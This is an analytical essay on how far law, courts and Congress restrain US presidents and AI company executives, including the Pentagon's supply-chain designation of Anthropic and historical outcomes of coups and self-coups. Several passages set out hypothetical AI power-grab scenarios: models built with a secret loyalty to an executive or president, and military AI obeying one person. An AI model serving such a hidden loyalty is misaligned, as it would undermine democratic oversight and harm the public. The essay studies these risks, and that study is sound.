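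In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts 137 provisions that a president can activate by declaring an emergency. Some concern farming, but others would let a president take over communications facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. According to Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump’s unprecedented use of emergency powers*, a president could read the communications provision as giving him control of American internet traffic. He might then try to disconnect an AI company's data centres.

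Earlier counts of emergency provisions differ. A Senate committee found about 470 in 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021), and the Brennan Center listed 123 in 2019. Past administrations have also drafted emergency orders in advance and kept them secret. The Brennan Center has requested these "presidential emergency action documents" under freedom-of-information law, but so little is public that nobody outside government can say what powers the administrations claimed in them.

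### Why Congress can seldom end an emergency

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a brief notice. More than 40 emergencies were in force in 2025, according to *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on how AI could expand presidential power.

The 1976 act originally let majorities in both houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's consent. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in a deportation case that Congress may not make binding decisions this way, because the Constitution requires it to submit them to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply. To end an emergency, it must now pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house, so if every member votes, a president can keep an emergency going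 with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Congress voted twice to end it, and he vetoed both resolutions. The Cato Institute notes that majorities of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate were not enough to override him. In March 2025 House leaders avoided a vote on some of his tariff emergencies by passing a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count towards the National Emergencies Act's deadline. Congress has ended only one emergency, according to POGO's *The sweeping presidential powers allowed by national emergencies*. That was the Covid-19 emergency, and Joe Biden signed the resolution.

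### Sanctions, production orders and troops

The declared emergencies mostly rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He may then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest, and anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to 20 years in prison. AI companies have foreign investors, customers and chip suppliers, so the act could cover many of their transactions. But he may take ownership of property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only if the property belongs to a foreign enemy, as Goitein points out.

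Without declaring an emergency, a president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, if he finds this necessary for national defence. Wilful refusal can bring a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Biden used the act in a 2023 executive order that made AI developers report on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office. Lawyers disagree about whether the act could force a company to make something it does not already sell, such as a model without its usual restrictions. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, which gives it more control over these powers than it has over a declared emergency.

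The Insurrection Act, a collection of laws passed between 1792 and 1874, lets a president send troops into a state that asks for help. He can also send them without the state's consent if he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He must first order the people involved to disperse. The act is the main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act sets no time limit on a deployment and gives Congress no vote on it. In 1827 the Supreme Court said that the president alone decides when to call out the militia, but it is unclear how closely a modern court would examine such a decision.

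### What the courts have stopped

The leading precedent against a president is *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his actions, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and lowest when he acts against Congress's will. Truman's power was at its lowest because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes and decided against it.

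In 2025 Donald Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), applying them to most imports. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the act lets a president "regulate" imports but does not mention taxes, and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

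Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs months earlier but let them continue during the appeals. By the time Trump lost, the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. He imposed replacement tariffs within hours under another statute, which has a 150-day limit, so the ruling still restricted him. But a president who needed an unlawful power for only a year could have used it for most of that year.

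Courts acted faster on troop deployments. In October 2025 Trump tried to send hundreds of National Guard soldiers to Chicago over the governor's objections. He relied on a statute that applies if there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or if a president cannot enforce the law "with the regular forces". Two lower courts rejected his claim that protests against immigration agents were a rebellion, GBH (2025) reported, and a judge blocked the deployment within days. On 23 December the Supreme Court voted six to three not to lift the block, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025).

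The justices thought that "regular forces" probably meant the military. Trump would therefore have had to show that he could lawfully use soldiers to enforce the law in Illinois, and that they would not be enough. He could not show this because he had "not invoked a statute that provides an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act", according to the order (quoted in Richardson, 2025, *Supreme Court Won’t Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois*). The Insurrection Act is such a statute, so a president could still try to invoke it.

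Rozenshtein had argued in October 2025 that courts defer "almost automatically" when a president cites national security and an emergency. These rulings suggest that he overstated this. But neither Supreme Court ruling rejected a president's judgment that the country was in danger, and the Court might hesitate to do so during a real attack. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the power grid. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and his own constitutional authority, and the government starts monitoring all network traffic. The attack ends within two days, but the surveillance stays in place. Past emergencies usually ended, but he thinks AI could make the threat permanent. The president might also rely on his own AI systems to assess it.

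### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Trump administration acted against an AI company without declaring an emergency. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified military networks. The company's terms forbade using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

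The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February. He said the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He said these threats contradicted each other because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

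On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would cut Anthropic off. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, saying that it contained similar limits. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic learned of it by email the next day. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive such a label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

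Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in California, where a federal judge on 27 August set aside the designation made under one statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Enforcing a contract in good faith was neither sabotage nor subversion, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported that the judge also found that the Pentagon had violated the company's freedom of speech.

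Anthropic lost in Washington. The federal appeals court there had refused to suspend the ban in the spring, after weighing what it saw as mainly financial harm to Anthropic against the needs of a military at war. On 25 September it upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers anyone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

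Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. Otherwise, she argued, the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing terms that officials dislike. According to the National Law Review, the broader reading would cover a software supplier able to cut off a customer who does not pay.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court has not announced a decision, so the ban remains in force.

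The government excluded Anthropic without anyone accusing Amodei of a crime, and left him to contest the decision afterwards. The pressure did not make Anthropic change its terms. Other federal agencies may still use Claude, and the appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. If Katsas's reading survives, a president planning a self-coup could use it to drop any supplier whose models refuse to help and buy from one whose models would help.

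### Could military AI legally obey one person?

The limits of a contract for "all lawful uses" depend on what the law allows. Davidson suggested that current law might allow the armed forces to program robots to follow the commander in chief. He is probably right about a robot that takes lawful orders directly from whoever is president at the time. By statute, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the senior regional commanders, "unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president may shorten it.

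Military law requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders, and officers swear to support the Constitution without promising to obey the president. These duties apply to people, and no statute requires engineers to design military robots to refuse unlawful orders. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the secretary of defense can rewrite it, and the president can dismiss a secretary who refuses to do so.

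The law restricts how a president uses such robots more than how he has them built. Using army drones to police a city would violate the Posse Comitatus Act unless he had invoked the Insurrection Act or another exception applied. Another statute makes it a crime for officials to station "troops or armed men" at a polling place, except to repel armed enemies. Lawyers could argue over whether a drone counts as either, but a judge would probably look to the law's purpose.

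This leaves a gap between when the system is built and when it is used. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have been injured or are about to be, and a setting inside a classified weapon has not yet hurt anyone. Congress could forbid the setting or refuse to pay for it, but it would first have to learn that the setting exists. Rozenshtein calls this problem a "double black box," a phrase he borrows from the law professor Ashley Deeks, because national-security secrecy hides AI that even its designers cannot fully explain. A president could also veto the ban, and Congress would again need two thirds of each house to override the veto.

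### Directing prosecutors and regulators

A president can dismiss the attorney general. The 2024 immunity ruling confirmed that a president also faces no criminal liability for telling the Justice Department whom to investigate. After Watergate, administrations adopted policies to keep the White House out of individual cases, but a president can ignore those policies.

In September 2025 Trump publicly urged his attorney general to prosecute several opponents, including the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. The federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, who had doubted the evidence, left his post. Lindsey Halligan, a former personal lawyer to Trump who had never prosecuted a case, replaced him and obtained indictments of Comey within days and of James within weeks. In November a judge dismissed both cases because Halligan's appointment was unlawful,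 and two grand juries then declined to re-indict James. So a president can start a prosecution much more easily than he can win one, but the defendant still has to hire lawyers and live with the charge.

The government can drop a prosecution even when a judge suspects its motives. In February 2025 the Justice Department ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop a corruption case against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York. Their acting head, Danielle Sassoon, resigned instead of complying. Judge Dale Ho wrote that the affair "smacks of a bargain" to drop the case in exchange for Adams's help with immigration enforcement. Both sides denied this. Despite his suspicion, Ho dismissed the case because a judge cannot force the government to prosecute.

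Until 2026, some regulators had more protection from dismissal than prosecutors did. Federal law allowed a president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1935. Trump dismissed a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any of these grounds. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it on his behalf.

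On the same day, the Court kept the removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the Fed's distinct history. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. The ruling left open whether he can directly dismiss more junior officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take back the powers it has given these agencies.

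Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* predicts that the Supreme Court's decision will strengthen Trump's control over agencies including those that regulate the stock market and communications. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates what Anthropic tells its shareholders. A president who wanted to end either inquiry or make it more aggressive could now dismiss the commissioners who disagreed.

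A president's lawyers might also cite *Slaughter* to defend AI that follows only his orders, since the Court treated unified control of the executive branch as a constitutional requirement. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make such control practical for the first time by applying the president's preferences to decisions throughout the government. But the Court was deciding whom a president may dismiss, and a dismissed official can still tell the press or Congress what she refused to do. There would be no such witness if an AI system that never refused did her job instead.

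### Pardons

A president can pardon any federal crime at any time after it is committed, even before charges are filed. He cannot pardon future crimes, state crimes or civil liability to other people, but he can promise an executive a pardon before the crime takes place.

Trump pardoned several business leaders in 2025. In March he pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom a judge had sentenced to four years in prison for defrauding investors. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to Trump's campaign. The pardon ended prosecutors' attempt to recover about $680 million for shareholders. The same month Trump pardoned the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and the company that ran it, so a president could presumably pardon an AI company as well as its chief executive.

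In October, President Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Zhao had served four months in prison for failing to prevent money laundering. Earlier that year, an Abu Dhabi fund had used a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance. The White House said that the Biden administration had persecuted Zhao. This does not prove that anyone bought a pardon, but an executive could reasonably conclude that it helps to be useful to the president.

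Whether a president can pardon himself is unsettled. In August 1974, four days before Nixon resigned, the Justice Department advised that a president cannot, because nobody may be the judge in his own case. It added that a president could temporarily hand over power to the vice-president, who could then pardon him. Supporters of self-pardons argue that the Constitution excludes only impeachment from the pardon power. Trump claimed the right in 2018, but no president has pardoned himself and no court has ruled on the question. A self-pardon would be most useful for private crimes, since official acts already have some immunity.

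### The threat of jail

In November 2026 Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that his administration had threatened the head of a big AI company with arrest. According to Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns*, he said the government had received a report that the person was "doing something bad with AI". By his account, the administration told the executive to expect arrest the next morning and to go home and kiss his wife good night. Trump said the executive then "totally changed everything".

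Trump's claim is uncorroborated, so it should not count as evidence that the law restrained anyone. NDTV Profit notes that he gave no name, charge or description of the conduct, and no executive has publicly confirmed the story. If something like it did happen, the executive gave way overnight without seeing a judge. A president cannot lawfully jail a person on his own authority, because federal agents need probable cause to make an arrest and must bring the person promptly before a court. But an executive who gives in that evening never gets to make this argument. The public also cannot know whether she was stopped from doing something dangerous or something lawful that the president disliked.

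### Restraint or coercion

Much of the law that restrains AI executives therefore depends on people the president can direct. Suppose federal investigators discover that a chief executive has built a secret loyalty into models sold to the army. An honest president would let them arrest her. A president who wanted to stay in power could offer to drop the case if she transferred the loyalty to him, and promise a pardon if anyone later found out. Her fear of prison would help him recruit her, whereas an executive who had broken no law would find it easier to refuse.

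State prosecutors, shareholders and foreign governments could still act without the president's consent, but they would first have to learn of his bargain with the executive, and some would need years. Federal employees might also resign and talk, as Sassoon did. So an executive's legal exposure is good evidence that someone could stop her if she acted alone under a president who enforces the law. It is much weaker evidence if the president is her partner, and her exposure may help him if he is the one plotting.

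In the same interview Trump said that China's only guardrail on AI is whatever Xi Jinping decides, and that his own power was "not quite that strong". The Communist Party, which Xi leads, supervises China's courts, prosecutors and police, and in 2017 the country's chief justice publicly denounced judicial independence as a Western error. Anti-corruption investigators can hold people for months without a lawyer. They detained Bao Fan, one of China's best-known investment bankers, in 2023. In 2020 a court sentenced the property executive Ren Zhiqiang to 18 years for corruption, months after he wrote an essay that appeared to call Xi a clown. Chinese AI executives are therefore extremely vulnerable to detention and prosecution, while Xi faces hardly any legal risk. This makes a corporate coup less likely in China, but it also leaves executives almost no legal way to refuse to help a leader tighten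 his control.

People harmed by an emergency measure can sue to stop it, and Congress can vote to end the emergency. A judge can block a measure within days, as in Chicago, but the tariffs lasted about a year. The president usually loses only the measure and faces no personal penalty. He cannot overrule a judge, but he can veto Congress's resolution, try another statute, dismiss federal officials who investigate him and pardon the people who helped him.

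## How often executives and leaders have been punished

The law gives a sitting president far more protection than it gives an AI executive. The courts' actual treatment of the two groups is harder to compare because researchers have counted cases differently. Political scientists have tracked national leaders after they left office, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Legal scholars have started with companies that settled criminal cases and counted how often prosecutors also charged a person.

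### Leaders after they lose power

*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of the leaders of 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. About 75 per cent of these leaders were not exiled, imprisoned or killed within a year of leaving office. The dataset counts house arrest as imprisonment and sheltering in a foreign embassy as exile. It lists whoever actually held power, which means the prime minister in a parliamentary system and usually the party chairman in a communist state.

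Leaders' fates depended heavily on how they left office. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) found that about 8 per cent of leaders who left under the normal rules, for instance by losing an election, faced exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those who lost power irregularly, usually through force or the threat of it.

Courts had little to do with most of these punishments. Goemans points out that people who stage a coup have good reason to jail, banish or kill the leader they have overthrown, who might otherwise gather supporters and return. The one-year limit also excludes the outcomes of slow trials. Jair Bolsonaro left Brazil's presidency in January 2023 but was not convicted until September 2025, so a dataset with this limit would probably list him as unpunished.

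Before 1990, prosecutors had charged only a handful of former leaders with abuses committed in office. Open Society Foundations' *The Era of Accountability* (2009) reports that at least 69 had since been prosecuted for serious human-rights violations or economic crimes. The news site Axios later counted at least 78 countries that had jailed or prosecuted a former leader since 2000. Neither figure shows what share of leaders were prosecuted, because neither includes those who were never charged. Many of the cases concerned corruption rather than attempts to keep power.

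### How often coups and self-coups succeed

Researchers count coups, in which other people remove the leader, separately from self-coups, in which the leader seizes more power. Powell and Thyne, who keep a widely used list of coups, count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, counting only those that were rapid and illegal.

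Three other projects allow a comparison of success rates. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists coups and plots that were never attempted. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* compares leaders who took office through a coup with those who stayed in office through a self-coup. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, count only self-coups by democratically elected leaders.

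| Source | What it counts | Period | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center | Coups, leaving out 281 plots that were never carried out | 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 472 (54%) |
| *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* | Self-coups | 1945–2020 | 106 | 86 (81%) |
| Chin and Wright in Asia Times | Self-coups by elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 | More than four in five |

A leader who already commands the army and the civil service therefore succeeds much more often than an outsider who has to win them over. But leaders choose when to try, and presumably most who expected to fail never tried, so we can't infer from the 81 per cent how an average president would fare.

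The definitions also leave out slower methods. Chin and Wright exclude Bolivia's president Evo Morales, who escaped his term limit in 2017 with court approval, because the procedure was constitutional. *Incumbent takeovers*, a broader dataset of leaders expanding their own power, lists 495 cases involving 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019.

Of the 46 attempts that Chin and Wright count, at most nine failed. Among the leaders who failed, only Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic stayed in office for more than a year afterwards, and he had to agree to an early election in which he would not stand. Leaders who fail therefore almost always lose office, but nine cases are too few to estimate how often they go to prison.

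Leaders who succeed in seizing power are not entirely safe either. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, 158 of the 308 leaders who came to power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also lost it irregularly, compared with 213 of the 1,472 who came to power by the rules. If Goemans's figure holds and 80 per cent of those 158 were exiled, jailed or killed, then about two in five people who seize a state eventually meet one of those fates. The danger comes mostly from armed rivals, and the estimate is very rough because it combines two different periods.

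### Yoon Suk Yeol

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10.30 pm on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition, which controlled the legislature, of being "anti-state" forces. The German research institute GIGA (2025) describes how elite military units set out to occupy key institutions. Legislators pushed past the soldiers and police surrounding the National Assembly. Shortly after 1 am, all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Yoon announced at roughly 4.30 am that he would comply, according to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, which argues that the country's democracy barely survived.

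Yoon's attempt at martial law failed within six hours because legislators reached the chamber and the soldiers didn't use force to stop them. No court or prosecutor played any part. Yoon had not secured the support of his own party's leaders beforehand, which Chin and Wright call very unusual. GIGA suggests that a less amateurish attempt might have worked.

The legal response to South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law was quick compared with similar cases. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December 2024. Investigators arrested him in January 2025 on their second attempt, after his guards blocked the first. A judge freed him in March, the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April, and he returned to detention in July.

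In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He appealed, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (Anews, 2026). His only final sentence over martial law so far is for lesser offences. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reported that the judges upheld a seven-year sentence in July for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying and then destroying the martial law proclamation, and using his guards to resist arrest.

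Prosecutors have had more trouble proving the intent of Han Duck-soo, who was prime minister at the time. A court sentenced him to 23 years for helping Yoon, and an appeals court reduced this to 15. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back by nine votes to three. It agreed that martial law had been illegal but found too little proof that Han had called a cabinet meeting to help Yoon, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Han had testified that he tried to talk Yoon out of declaring martial law. The judges did not overturn the finding that he discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media, and he remains in custody.

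A leader sentenced to life in prison may be released early. South Korean courts had convicted and jailed four earlier presidents, and all four were later pardoned. One was Chun Doo-hwan, a general who took power in stages in 1979 and 1980 and ruled until 1988. A court sentenced him to death in 1996, an appeals court reduced the sentence to life in prison, and he was free by the end of 1997.

### Jair Bolsonaro

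Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022. Prosecutors said that he then tried to win the armed forces' support for a decree overturning the result, and that the plot included plans to kill Lula. The commanders of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to help. Bolsonaro's term ended on schedule, and a week later, on 8 January 2023, his supporters ransacked government buildings in the capital.

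In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court voted four to one to convict former president Jair Bolsonaro and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. Associated Press' *Brazil's Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's 27-year sentence* (2026) lists five counts: attempting a coup, attempting to abolish democratic rule by violence, taking part in an armed criminal organisation, and two counts of damaging property. He is the first former Brazilian president to be convicted of attempting a coup.

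Bolsonaro spent about four months of his sentence in custody. In March 2026 Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who supervised the case, let Bolsonaro serve it at home while recovering from pneumonia, and he is still there. Prosecutors had named Moraes as another of the plot's intended victims, so it has been easy for Bolsonaro's supporters to argue that the trial was unfair.

Bolsonaro's sentence may be reduced. In December 2025 Congress passed a law that reduces punishments for the plot and the riot, and this spring it overrode Lula's veto. *Decisão do STF pode reduzir prisão de Bolsonaro* (Neves, 2026) explains that judges would no longer add together the full sentences for attempting a coup and for attempting to abolish democratic rule if both crimes arose from the same events. They would instead take the heavier sentence and increase it. Prisoners covered by the law could also move to a milder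 regime after serving a sixth of their time. Infobae's *El Supremo fallará en diciembre sobre la ley que reduce penas* (2026) reports an estimate that Bolsonaro's time under the strictest regime would fall from seven years to about two years and three months.

Moraes suspended the law in May, days after it took effect. The full court is now voting online, from 4 to 15 December, on whether the law is constitutional (Silva, 2026, *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms*). Any member could delay the result until March by asking for more time. The October 2026 election mattered at least as much, because Lula's opponent in the final round was Bolsonaro's son Flávio, who might well have pardoned his father.

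### Alberto Fujimori

Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, succeeded where Yoon and Bolsonaro failed. On 5 April 1992 he sent soldiers to close Congress, suspended the constitution and began dismissing judges. Most Peruvians supported him at the time because the country was in a guerrilla war and an economic crisis. A new constitution followed in 1993, and he won re-election in 1995.

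Fujimori stayed in power for more than eight years after the self-coup. A leaked video of his intelligence chief bribing a congressman brought the government down in late 2000. Fujimori flew to Japan and sent his resignation by fax. Japan treated him as a citizen and would not extradite him, but in 2005 he travelled to Chile, apparently hoping to return to Peruvian politics. Chile arrested him and extradited him to Peru two years later.

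In April 2009 a court sentenced Fujimori to 25 years in prison for his responsibility for two massacres by an army death squad and for two kidnappings. Soldiers had seized one of the kidnapping victims, a journalist, during the self-coup, but Fujimori did not go to prison for closing Congress. He left prison for good in December 2023, under a disputed pardon, and died the following September.

A Seoul court sentenced Yoon for insurrection a little over 14 months after the night of martial law, and Brazil took almost three years to convict Bolsonaro. Peru took 17 years after Fujimori's self-coup to give him his longest sentence, and could do so only because he had lost power for unrelated reasons and then left Japan for Chile, which extradited him. Pedro Castillo, who became Peru's president in 2021, tried to dissolve Congress in December 2022 and was under arrest within hours. In November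 2025 a court sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison. Fujimori had done much the same thing, and the main difference was that the army supported him.

### When prosecutors charge executives

American prosecutors often settle with a large company instead of trying it. The company pays a penalty and promises to reform, and the prosecutors agree to drop the criminal case or not to file one. For his article *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, the law professor Brandon Garrett collected 306 of these agreements, made between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors had charged individual officers or employees in connection with only 104 of them, or 34 per cent. Those charged were mostly middle managers, and fewer than half of those convicted went to prison.

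In a typical case, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion over its employees' deception of regulators about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, after two of the aircraft had crashed and killed 346 people. Prosecutors charged one person, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Dennis Muilenburg, the former chief executive, was never charged with a crime, but he paid the SEC $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors.

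Garrett's 34 per cent is not comparable with the 25 per cent of leaders who suffered exile, prison or death, so the two figures do not show that executives fare worse. His figure is the share of companies caught breaking the law where prosecutors charged anybody, however junior. The other is a share of leaders in Archigos, most of whom may have committed no crime. A fair comparison would need the shares of lawbreaking chief executives and lawbreaking leaders who went to prison, but nobody knows how many chief executives or leaders broke the law.

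Enforcement has probably weakened since Garrett wrote. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research group at Syracuse University, found that federal white-collar prosecutions fell by about half between 2011 and 2021, though probably few of those defendants ran large companies. The SEC brought 431 new cases in the year to September 2024 and obtained orders barring 124 people from serving as officers or directors of public companies. The number of new cases fell by more than a quarter the following year.

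Politics can also end a case that is almost ready for trial. In 2019 prosecutors charged the former president and the former chief legal officer of Cognizant, a technology company, with authorising a $2 million bribe to officials in India. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the law against foreign bribery, and two months later the Justice Department dropped the case.

The prison sentences of Elizabeth Holmes and Sam Bankman-Fried are outliers. Holmes received 11 years and three months in November 2022 for defrauding Theranos's investors. Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, received 25 years in March 2024 for taking billions of dollars from its customers. Bahamian police had arrested him in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, and a New York jury convicted him less than a year later.

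These two cases show that an American court can quickly imprison a famous founder for decades. But both companies had failed. Their investors had lost heavily and wanted somebody to blame, and three of Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him. The head of a profitable AI company, with loyal staff and government contracts, would be much closer to Muilenburg's position. However, prosecutors would surely put more effort into a case in which the state was the victim, and neither Boeing nor Theranos had threatened the government.

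### Private actors who took power

No modern chief executive has tried to take over a major state, so the nearest evidence comes from the East India Company, a London trading company with a royal charter and its own army. In 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded its troops in Bengal, conspired with one of the ruler's generals, won a battle at Plassey and put the general on the throne. Eight years later the company obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and went on to govern much of India.

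Parliament investigated Clive, and in 1773 the House of Commons found that he had received £234,000, an immense fortune at the time. The House did not punish him, and added that he had rendered "great and meritorious services" to his country.

Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the East India Company from 1772 to 1785, came closer to punishment. The Commons impeached him in 1787 over extortion, corruption and his treatment of Indian rulers. The House of Lords tried him from February 1788 to April 1795 and acquitted him of every charge. His defence cost him about £70,000, and the company rescued him with a pension. Even his accusers mostly objected to how the company had ruled Bengal rather than to its seizure of the territory. Parliament brought the company under control through a series of statutes, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

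Parliament could try Warren Hastings because the East India Company had seized power in India and left the British government intact. If an executive took over the United States, there would be no higher legislature to impeach her.

Hawaii was an independent kingdom until January 1893, when a committee of 13 men, mostly businessmen and lawyers of American or European descent, overthrew Queen Liliuokalani. The American minister in Honolulu supported them by landing more than 160 sailors and marines. President Grover Cleveland's investigator blamed the minister, and Cleveland asked the new government to step aside if the queen would grant its members an amnesty. The new government refused, and Cleveland did not use force. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898 and made Sanford Dole, who had led the new government, its first territorial governor.

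The new rulers held a political trial of the queen after her supporters attempted an uprising in 1895. A military court convicted her of knowing about the uprising and failing to report it. She spent about eight months confined to a room in her palace.

The American authorities never prosecuted Samuel Zemurray for financing the 1911 expedition to Honduras, and he later ran United Fruit, the largest company in the banana industry.

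A 2004 plot to overthrow President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea failed, and several of the plotters went to prison. Simon Mann, a former British officer who had helped run private military companies, planned to replace Obiang with an exiled politician, apparently in return for money and influence in the oil-rich state. Police in Zimbabwe arrested Mann and about 70 others that March, after their plane landed in Harare to collect weapons. Mann served about four years there before Zimbabwe handed him over to Equatorial Guinea. A court there sentenced him to 34 years, but Obiang pardoned him in November 2009.

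The people accused of financing the plot were punished less severely than those who boarded the plane. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, admitted in a South African court that he had helped to finance a helicopter, but said he had not known about a coup when he first agreed to do so. He received a fine of about $500,000 and a suspended sentence. Ely Calil, a businessman whom Mann named as a leading organiser, denied involvement and never stood trial. A chief executive who planned a seizure of power would be more like Calil than Mann, unless she could use AI instead of hired soldiers, in which case there would be no soldiers to arrest.

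### What the counts leave out

There have been too few private seizures of power to calculate a punishment rate, and the famous ones are not a random sample. Bengal, Hawaii and Honduras are well known partly because the plotters won. William Walker, an American adventurer, was tried in the United States for launching an illegal invasion of Mexico, and the jury acquitted him in eight minutes. He made himself president of Nicaragua with a private army in 1856, lost the country within a year, and was executed by a Honduran firing squad in 1860.

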